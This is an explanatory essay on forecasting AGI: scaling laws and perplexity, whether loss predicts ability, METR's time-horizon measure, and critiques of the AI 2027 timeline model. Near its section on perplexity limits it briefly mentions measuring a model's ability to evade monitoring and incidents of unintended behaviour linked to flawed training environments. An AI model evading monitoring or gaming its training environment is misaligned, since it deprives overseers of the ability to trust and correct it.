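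Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. A loss of 3 bits corresponds to a perplexity of 2³ = 8, the same uncertainty as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

### The formula and its range

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow, and that some of the trends held while the inputs grew more than ten-million-fold. In 2022 a DeepMind team gave the curve its standard form:

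*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*.

Here *N* is how many adjustable numbers the model has, and *D* is how many tokens it trains on. *E* is the surprise that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows.

The team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion adjustable numbers each, and found that the five constants that best matched the losses were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28, with loss measured with natural logarithms instead of in bits. The first row below uses the size and amount of training data of Chinchilla, the large model they then built, and the other rows extend the formula. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*.

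| Model size | Training tokens | Relative computing power | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.75 |

The first hundredfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by 0.13, and the second by only 0.06. The constants are also less certain than they look. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula using data reconstructed from one of the original charts. They estimated the floor at about 1.82, which would mean that no amount of computing power could reach the 1.81 in the second row.

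The law predicts well within its range. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, its engineers accurately predicted the final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Their forecast had an exact target and measured inputs. But nobody has an agreed derivation of the scaling law, whereas astronomers can derive an eclipse's path from the laws of motion. Theorists have obtained curves of this shape from different assumptions. In one account, the exponents depend on the effective number of dimensions in the data. In another, a network learns many separate skills, starting with those it needs most often, and the smooth curve is the sum of many small, sudden drops in loss. Without a settled theory, nobody can calculate where the law will stop holding.

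### From falling loss to AGI

Many people infer from this curve that AGI is on its way. Their inference has three premises:

1. Loss will keep falling as developers scale up their models.
2. Lower loss brings more ability.
3. Enough ability is general intelligence.

If all three are true, continued scaling leads to AGI, but the formula contains no dates. To estimate the year AGI will arrive, a forecaster also has to predict how fast developers will add computing power and text, and how much better they will become at using both.

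The supply of text is limited. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people. The table's third row would use nearly half of that, and a fourth row would need several times more than exists. Developers can partly make up the shortfall with text that models generate. They also keep improving their methods, which changes the constants in the formula. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold every year.

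Outsiders often don't know the inputs to a scaling law either. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes this as far below outside estimates. Anyone who had used those estimates in a scaling law would have entered too high a figure for compute.

The loss of OpenAI's models has fallen unevenly over time. In November 2026, the company's chief scientist published the losses of its models back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI measured them on its internal source code, so they aren't comparable with those in the table above. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* ("OpenAI wants to measure the pace of AI by perplexity") (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the main figures.

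| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | below 0.8 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |

The table obscures how unevenly loss has fallen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and that the steep fall began with GPT-5.3. A forecaster who extended the flat stretch at the end of 2025 would have missed this fall, and one who extends the steep stretch now could be just as wrong by predicting too large a fall.

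The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement. One reason to doubt the curve is that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code in particular. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admitted it had little unseen text to test on. The first premise is still the best supported of the three, because loss has kept falling over the long run, though nobody has predicted the rate well.

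### Smooth progress and sudden jumps

The second premise is harder to test because a small change in loss can mean a large change or almost no change in what a model can do. Suppose a task needs 100 steps in a row and a single mistake ruins it. If mistakes are independent and the model gets each step right with probability *p*, it finishes the task with probability *p*¹⁰⁰.

| Success per step | Mistakes per 1,000 steps | Success on the whole task |
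|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 10 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 1 | 90% |

Each model in this table makes a tenth as many mistakes as the one before, so progress is steady. A tester who counts finished tasks would see the models go from useless, to succeeding more than a third of the time, to fairly reliable. Counting correct steps instead gives 90%, 99% and 99.9%, which could suggest that progress has almost stopped.

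In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described dozens of "emergent" abilities, on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that most of these jumps came from how the tasks were scored. Over 92% of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic problems, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size.

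Partial credit makes a curve easier to extrapolate, but people usually want finished work. Cornelißen mentions a 2026 benchmark, SWE-CoWork, on which the best coding agents pass almost two thirds of the individual tests but complete only 8 of 101 tasks. Even if a forecaster knew that the test pass rate would rise to 80% next year, they couldn't tell how many tasks the agents would complete, because that depends on how the remaining failures are spread across tasks. If the agents failed just one test in every task, they could pass nearly all the tests without completing any of the tasks.

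The number of steps also matters. The model that finishes 90% of 100-step tasks would finish only 37% of 1,000-step tasks. But a model may be able to correct its mistakes. If a model that gets 99% of steps right also notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective success rate is 99.9% per step, and it finishes 90% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. Learning to check its work can therefore help a model as much as making a tenth as many mistakes in the first place.

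### Does loss predict benchmark results?

Some studies find a close connection between loss and benchmark results. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss got about the same benchmark results, regardless of size. On some benchmarks, results stayed near chance until the loss fell below a threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, who helped discover the scaling law and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

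Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho collected earlier data in 2025 and found that results on particular tasks followed a predictable scaling trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. These findings are compatible with those of Du and colleagues, who compared models with similar training, because conditions varied much more across the wider collection.

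A model can also have lower loss but be less accurate, because loss depends on how much probability the model gives the right answer, while accuracy depends only on whether it gives that answer more than any other. For example, two models might answer ten questions with two possible answers each. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 every time, so it gets all ten right with an average loss of 0.67 in natural logarithms. Model B gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on eight questions and 0.40 on the other two, so it gets only eight right, but its average loss is lower, at 0.19.

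*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses this trade-off between confidence and accuracy in general. It also proves that if a compact transformer model predicts at least one sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence on which it has very low perplexity but still makes a wrong prediction. The theorem doesn't show how often people would encounter such sequences, and lower loss may still be a good guide over many varied texts.

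Forecasters can also predict benchmark scores without using loss, which companies seldom publish. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways of doing this. Some predicted the score directly from computing power or release date, and others first predicted an intermediate measure of general strength. Early in 2025, the paper forecast that the best agents would fix 87% of the software faults in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, among the strongest models at the time, scored 80.9%. The forecast was somewhat too high but clearly informative. However, it concerned one benchmark less than a year ahead, which is much easier to forecast than AGI.

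### Ability that loss does not register

The most serious problem for the second premise is what developers do after pretraining. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its successes on practice tasks. They have also taught models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which uses more computing power per question. Neither method has much effect on pretraining loss.

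Kaplan demonstrates this with OpenAI's own losses and an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The method uses all the results together to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Faisal gives the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
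|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models differ by 22 points although their losses are almost identical. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but comes third. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, and scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI reported in 2024 that o1 solved 74% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics contest with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, a gain that a forecaster who watched only loss would not have expected.

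The timing fits too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning appeared, and it falls within the period when OpenAI's loss hardly moved.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tries to separate the two sources of progress. Ivanov measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each of 19 downloadable reasoning models, then fitted a linear formula that predicts the capability score from this loss and the release date. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (uncertainty range 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best downloadable models. The result was similar whether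 Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which weakens the worry that OpenAI's choice of source code distorted its curve.

These results support a limited version of the second premise. Faisal reports Kaplan's view that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. Lower loss generally makes a model more capable, but a forecast based on loss alone leaves out whatever developers add later. It can therefore predict new abilities too late, an error sceptics seldom expect.

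### Is enough ability general intelligence?

In the post *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) mainly disputes the third premise. Bouchard argues, much as Chollet does, that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little experience, and that a large stock of slowly acquired skills doesn't amount to it. Bouchard puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 0.1%.

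Its leading example is AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that reached the top league of the computer game StarCraft II. After studying human games, AlphaStar played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself. Bouchard generously supposes that a human professional plays 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, which comes to 23 years of play. On these figures, people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. People also adapt to their opponents. Some leading players believe that AlphaStar stopped rising in the rankings because opponents who met it repeatedly learned how to beat it, while it couldn't learn from them.

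Bouchard then gives five reasons why more computing power and data can't make up for slow learning.

Toby Ord calculates that scaling up reinforcement learning by the same factor again as developers already have would need a million data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year. This assumes that efficiency does not improve. If the computing power needed for a given result keeps falling sixfold a year, it will fall a millionfold in just under eight years, because 6^7.7 ≈ 1,000,000. The scale-up would then be possible in 2033, shortly after Bouchard's deadline, even if nobody built another data centre. The sixfold figure may not apply to reinforcement learning, but a forecast that ignores efficiency gains will be too pessimistic.

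Models learn much less well from video than from text, and Bouchard thinks AGI must be able to see. This is the kind of specific obstacle that an argument for a long timeline needs. But Bouchard says in a footnote that nobody has any idea when researchers will overcome it. Someone with no idea when a problem will be solved can't be 99.9% sure that it will take more than seven years.

There are hardly any recordings of psychotherapy sessions or private negotiations. The objection that models lack training data is therefore serious for those skills, unless models can learn them from related material, as human trainees partly do from books and role-play.

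Most jobs keep changing, and a model whose parameters stay fixed after training can't keep up. It can use new information in its prompt, and can often pick up a rule from a few examples there, but it doesn't keep what it learned. This is why GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' profile.

**Weak generalisation.** Bouchard asked why language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, and doubted that a further millionfold increase in scale would yield one. This argument is now out of date, because AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, within a year of Bouchard's post, and solved other open problems.

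The failure of the fifth reason doesn't refute the others, but it matters for the probability estimate, because an estimate below 0.1% leaves almost no room for error in the argument behind it. If Bouchard had allowed a 2% chance that the case against scaling was mistaken, and a 10% chance of AGI by 2032 if it was, those figures alone would have given 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2%, twice the stated maximum. Bouchard nevertheless became more confident soon after publishing, and put the chance of AGI before the end of 2034 at under 0.02%.

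Bui goes further and argues that present neural networks can't produce AGI at any scale, because they lack the structure that real understanding requires. The argument draws on philosophy and a critique of how people read scaling laws. It doesn't identify a task that such networks will fail, so it is hard to test and of little use to a forecaster who defines AGI by what a system can do.

Many researchers share the doubt about scaling but not Bouchard's confidence about dates. In a survey of 475 respondents published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. The question was only about the method, so a respondent who gave either answer could have expected researchers to find the missing ideas within five years, or never. It is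 also unclear whether "current approaches" included reasoning models, which were new at the time, so two people who gave the same answer may have had different technologies in mind.

### Two further kinds of scaling

In 2025, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to study how the results of reinforcement learning improve with more computing power. They found S-shaped curves, and used the early part of one long run to predict the rest. The curves flatten at a ceiling that depends on the training recipe. More computing power brings a model closer to that ceiling, but exceeding it takes a better recipe. This gives some support to Bouchard's view that reinforcement learning won't scale indefinitely, although researchers have kept finding better recipes.

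Computing power at the time of answering works differently. A model can reason for longer or try many times. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

The extra attempts are useful only if something can pick out the right one. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program against tests, and reinforcement learning also depends on being able to tell success from failure. This helps to explain why progress has been so fast in mathematics and programming. No such check exists for a therapist's advice or a company's strategy, and the results may take years to appear. The two newer kinds of scaling are therefore a stronger reply to Bouchard where success is easy to verify, and it is unclear how far the gains will spread to other work. They also don't make a model learn as quickly as a person does,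 which matters if AGI is defined by how efficiently a system learns.

### The proposal to limit perplexity

At the end of 2026, whether one number can stand for general ability became a practical question. Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to go further. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards before each step up.

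Pachocki argues that models soon get nearly full marks on any benchmark, whereas perplexity has remained the same measure for years, and that drops in perplexity have preceded new abilities. He expects further abilities that will transform the field to appear when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70. According to Cornelißen, he admits that he doesn't know what these abilities will be and that perhaps nobody is testing for them today.

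The input to this forecast is measured exactly, but its target is not stated, so almost any impressive result at a loss of 0.69 would seem to confirm it. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who commented on OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. New abilities did appear as loss fell, but people matched them to levels of loss only afterwards.

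Perplexity is an odd measure of how far AI exceeds people, because people are bad at predicting tokens. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked volunteers to guess the next token of ordinary web text, and the volunteers did worse than even small language models of the time. By this measure, machines passed human level years ago, when they couldn't do most jobs. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence has a similar problem, since people might score below fairly simple programs. A limit on perplexity would therefore have to be based on the abilities observed at each perplexity level, and no point on the scale would mark human level.

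Another difficulty, which Pachocki himself raises, is that nobody knows the lowest possible log-perplexity. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the avoidable loss if that floor is 0.60, but 88% if it is 0.68. Close to the floor, a tiny change in log-perplexity could accompany a large change in ability.

Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections. The first is that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The second is that companies could easily raise the loss without weakening the model. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. The third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended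 behaviour. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit") adds Anthropic's evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov's estimate suggests how much the first objection matters. If the leading companies' models behave like the downloadable ones, fixing perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that they do, especially if a limit led companies to put all their effort into later training. The estimate doesn't by itself defeat the proposal, since halving the pace might still be worthwhile, but it does show that perplexity accounts for only about half of what a forecaster would need to track.

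The two companies can't compare their curves directly, because each measures loss on its own data. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be. Kaplan wants companies to track three things alongside loss: a capability score for the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

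A capability score such as Epoch AI's index captures the gains that loss misses, but it reflects only what its benchmarks test. If few of them require a model to remember something for weeks, a model that can't do so will lose few points. The spacing of the scale is also a choice. Stretching its upper half would make progress seem to have sped up even more, without changing any model's rank. No one has established which score would count as AGI, either. Time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks a system can complete, at least use a unit that has meaning outside the tests.

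## Mathematical models of AGI timelines

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known early attempt to forecast a date from trends in computing power. Her 2020 report estimated when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

### Cotra's biological comparisons

Cotra used biology to estimate how much computing power developers would need to train such a system with the methods of 2020. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations per second, and 30 years is about 10⁹ seconds, so growing up takes about 10²⁴ operations. At the other extreme, she estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past performed about 10⁴¹ operations. She put roughly two thirds of her weight on estimates in between, which assumed a neural network that does about as much computation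 per second as a brain and extrapolated how much training it would need.

She then projected three trends: hardware gets cheaper, developers spend more, and better algorithms reduce the amount of computing required. If *R*(*t*) is the computing power required in year *t*, and *C*(*t*) is what the richest project could afford, then

P(transformative AI by year *t*) = P(*R*(*t*) ≤ *C*(*t*)).

The median came out at around 2050.

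The forecast date depends heavily on which comparison one trusts. The lowest and highest estimates differ by 17 powers of ten, or about 56 doublings. If falling prices, rising budgets and better algorithms together doubled the useful computing power every year, the choice of comparison alone could move the date by about 56 years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the main objection in 2021, arguing that the amount of computation a brain or evolution used is very weak evidence of how much a machine of a different design will need. An engineer in 1900 couldn't have worked out an aeroplane's fuel consumption from what a pigeon eats. Yudkowsky also noted that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict human-level machines by about 2010. Developers passed Cotra's lowest figure, 10²⁴ operations, by 2023, and few people thought the resulting models were transformative. She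 had given that figure a weight of only 5%, so this hardly refutes her model, but it shows that matching a biological total isn't enough.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She has since joined METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. In November 2026, she wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Her argument starts from what AI systems do, as most timeline models now try to, and doesn't use brains or evolution.

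### How METR measures time horizon

Most of these models have relied on METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a given probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. In simplified notation the curve is

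*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *p* is the agent's chance of success, and *b* sets how steeply that chance falls on longer tasks. When *t* equals *h* the chance is exactly 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Take an agent with *h* = 4 hours and *b* = 1. It has an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task, so its 80% horizon is one hour.

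METR's hours measure how difficult a task is for people, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because METR includes only work that is hard to split into independent pieces.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis in January with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

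Models soon became too capable for the tasks to measure precisely. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The interval was so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR can't locate the point where success drops to 50% without enough tasks on which the model fails. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

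METR replaced the chart in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new task set contains much longer tasks, so METR can again measure the leading models, but it has to estimate how long people would take. Even in January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Timing three people on one 1,000-hour task would take 3,000 hours of skilled work.

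### Objections to the measure

Critics object that programming is an unrepresentative sample of human work. METR agrees that its horizon doesn't apply to all intellectual tasks. Its follow-up work found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The choice of tasks matters even within programming. When METR changed its tasks in January, its horizon estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for an early version of GPT-4. METR acknowledged that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks and that the new ones probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

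The human times are another weak point. METR's professionals have about five years' experience on average, but they come to each task without an employee's background knowledge of it. METR says its figures therefore probably overestimate how long an expert would need, and it recommends reading a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or freelancer. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to include the uncertainty in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

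Equal ratios of time may not be equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses the data to estimate how difficulty for AI varies with the time a task takes humans, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so improving from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of any past speed-up in the trend could come from models passing through that range.

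The usual complaint about METR's 50% threshold is that a 50% success rate would be useless in most jobs. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. It expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. The 50% rate is also an average across tasks of a given length, and success on individual tasks varies widely. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

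The objection that tidy tests differ from messy work is harder to answer, and METR largely agrees with its critics on this point. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. Agents did worse on messier tasks in its original study, and much worse in later work when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. November's update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Epoch AI's Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the institute's own work, and none met its standard for employees.

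Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap between the benchmark and real work, using data that OpenAI and Google released about AI use by their own staff. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, real work would trail the benchmark by only a year and a half, since that is about five doublings at 3.6 months each. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. That is a much more serious problem for a forecast, because it means the growth rate is wrong as well as the level.

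### The model behind AI 2027

The most influential forecast to use time horizons is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. It describes month by month how AI could become superintelligent during 2027. Its timeline model predicted when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. This is a narrower target than AGI. The scenario assumes that such a coder would speed up AI research so much that superintelligence would follow within the year.

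Two of the forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, supplied separate judgements for a calculation with five steps:

1. Start from the 80% time horizon of the best model, then 15 minutes.
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of work, Lifland 10 years.
3. Choose how the horizon grows. The superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, got a weight of 45%.
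4. Add some months to make the system cheap and fast.
5. Shorten the result to allow for AI's help with research along the way.

The forecasters repeated this many times by computer, drawing most of the numbers at random from ranges they had chosen. They preferred a second, more complicated model, which begins when AI reaches a high score on a set of research tasks, extends the time horizon from there to a lower target, and then adds estimates for the remaining gaps between a benchmark and real work.

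### Infinitely many doublings in 40 months

The superexponential curve has an unusual property. Suppose the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is

*T* + *Tr* + *Tr*² + … + *Tr*^(*n*−1) = *T* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*).

If *r* is less than 1, *r*ⁿ shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the total time never exceeds *T*/(1 − *r*). With a first doubling of 4 months and *r* = 0.9, the limit is 4/0.1 = 40 months.

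| Doublings | Months passed | Horizon, starting from 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 8 hours |
| 10 | 26 | 6 working weeks |
| 20 | 35 | 130 working years |
| 40 | 39 | Over 100 million working years |
| Unlimited | 40 | Infinite |

With ordinary exponential growth and the same first doubling time, 40 doublings would take more than 13 years. A curve that becomes infinite at a definite moment has what mathematicians call a finite-time singularity, and its formula has no meaning after that moment. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the computational physicist who writes as titotal entered the year 2030 into one such formula and got a complex number.

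In *AI 2027* the first doubling took 4.5 months, so the limit was 45 months. The horizon required for a superhuman coder therefore makes little difference to the date. Jurkovic's threshold is about 10 doublings above 15 minutes and Lifland's is about 16. This disagreement moves the date by 28 months on an exponential curve, but by fewer than 8 on the superexponential one. The starting point matters even less. When a Reddit user replaced the 15 minutes in the full model with 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date remained in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

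The limit therefore depends almost entirely on *T* and *r*. Forecasters can estimate *T* from recent measurements, but the data provide little evidence about *r*, and small changes in *r* greatly change the limit. The limit would be 90 months if each doubling took 5% less time than the last, instead of 10%, and 30 months if each took 15% less.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 titotal examined the model's code and description, and found the reasons for this curve weak. The forecasters had argued that companies now release models sooner after training them. If so, earlier models were trained longer before their release, which makes true progress slower than release dates suggest, and Lifland agreed to drop the argument. The forecasters also pointed to faster progress in 2024, but that could equally reflect a one-off gain or a new, steady rate. Their claim that going from one-month to two-month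 tasks is easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks rested mostly on intuition. titotal suspected the opposite, since beginners can follow tutorials for short tasks but few tutorials exist for projects that take a year.

The model also fitted the past badly. Run backwards, it implied that AI's help made AI research 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of that help was 3% to 30%. The superexponential curve missed most of METR's earlier measurements. Random draws were meant to represent the forecasters' uncertainty, but every run used the same 10% reduction and 15-minute starting point.

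titotal was no kinder to the preferred model. Its description included a curve fitted to scores on the research tasks, but the code didn't use that curve. The forecasters entered the date of a high score by hand. Lifland replied that the curve had "informed" their choice and agreed to make this clear.

titotal's most general point concerns how little the data can decide. Two curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted METR's results about equally well. One became infinite by 2030, while on the other the horizon was still only a few months. titotal then drew six curves that one could defend with plausible stories about which data points to ignore, and they put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

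Another year and a half of measurements has narrowed the choice less than one might expect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about one hour in February 2025, and about 20 months later the best models had reached about 40 hours, a working week. The table shows what three simple rules project from the one-hour starting point.

| Rule | After 20 months | After 40 months |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 7 hours | 52 hours |
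| Doubles every 3.6 months | 47 hours | 2,200 hours |
| First doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one 10% less | 48 hours | 1.9 million hours |

The seven-month trend, which looked like the cautious choice in 2025, was much too slow. The 3.6-month rule and the superexponential curve agree almost exactly after 20 months but differ by a factor of more than 800 after 40. The comparison with the measurements is rough because METR changed its tasks between them, and the 3.6-month rule has the advantage of hindsight. The measurements therefore refute one kind of scepticism about fast progress, but they don't favour the superexponential curve over a fast exponential one.

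### The authors' replies

The forecasters first replied that the curve matters less in the model they prefer, and titotal agreed that changing the weight on the superexponential has little effect there, because the time horizon has less far to grow. That model depends instead on other judgements. By titotal's count, the estimated gaps make up about 24 of its 42 months, and nobody can check these estimates because the technology they describe doesn't exist yet.

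A later, longer reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, attributes the poor fit to the past largely to a bug in how the code calculated AI's help with research. Fixing that bug moved the median by about 9 months. Together, the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

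The authors still favour the superexponential curve, and now think it deserved more than 45%, because of how METR defines a task's length. If an AI is better than people at every task people can do, however long, there is no length at which it starts to fail, so its horizon is infinite. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of computing power, the horizon must reach infinity at some finite point, which an exponential curve never does. They add that very long tasks mostly require planning and noticing mistakes, and that these skills carry over from one long task to another more readily than specialised knowledge does.

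This is a better argument than those in the original model, but it shows only that growth must eventually become superexponential, not that the change begins at horizons of hours or weeks, or that each doubling should take 10% less time. Lifland himself guessed that the change would become substantial at horizons somewhere between weeks and months. His estimates of the difficulty of successive doublings, made without seeing what they implied, suggested that the chosen curve was too steep at short horizons.

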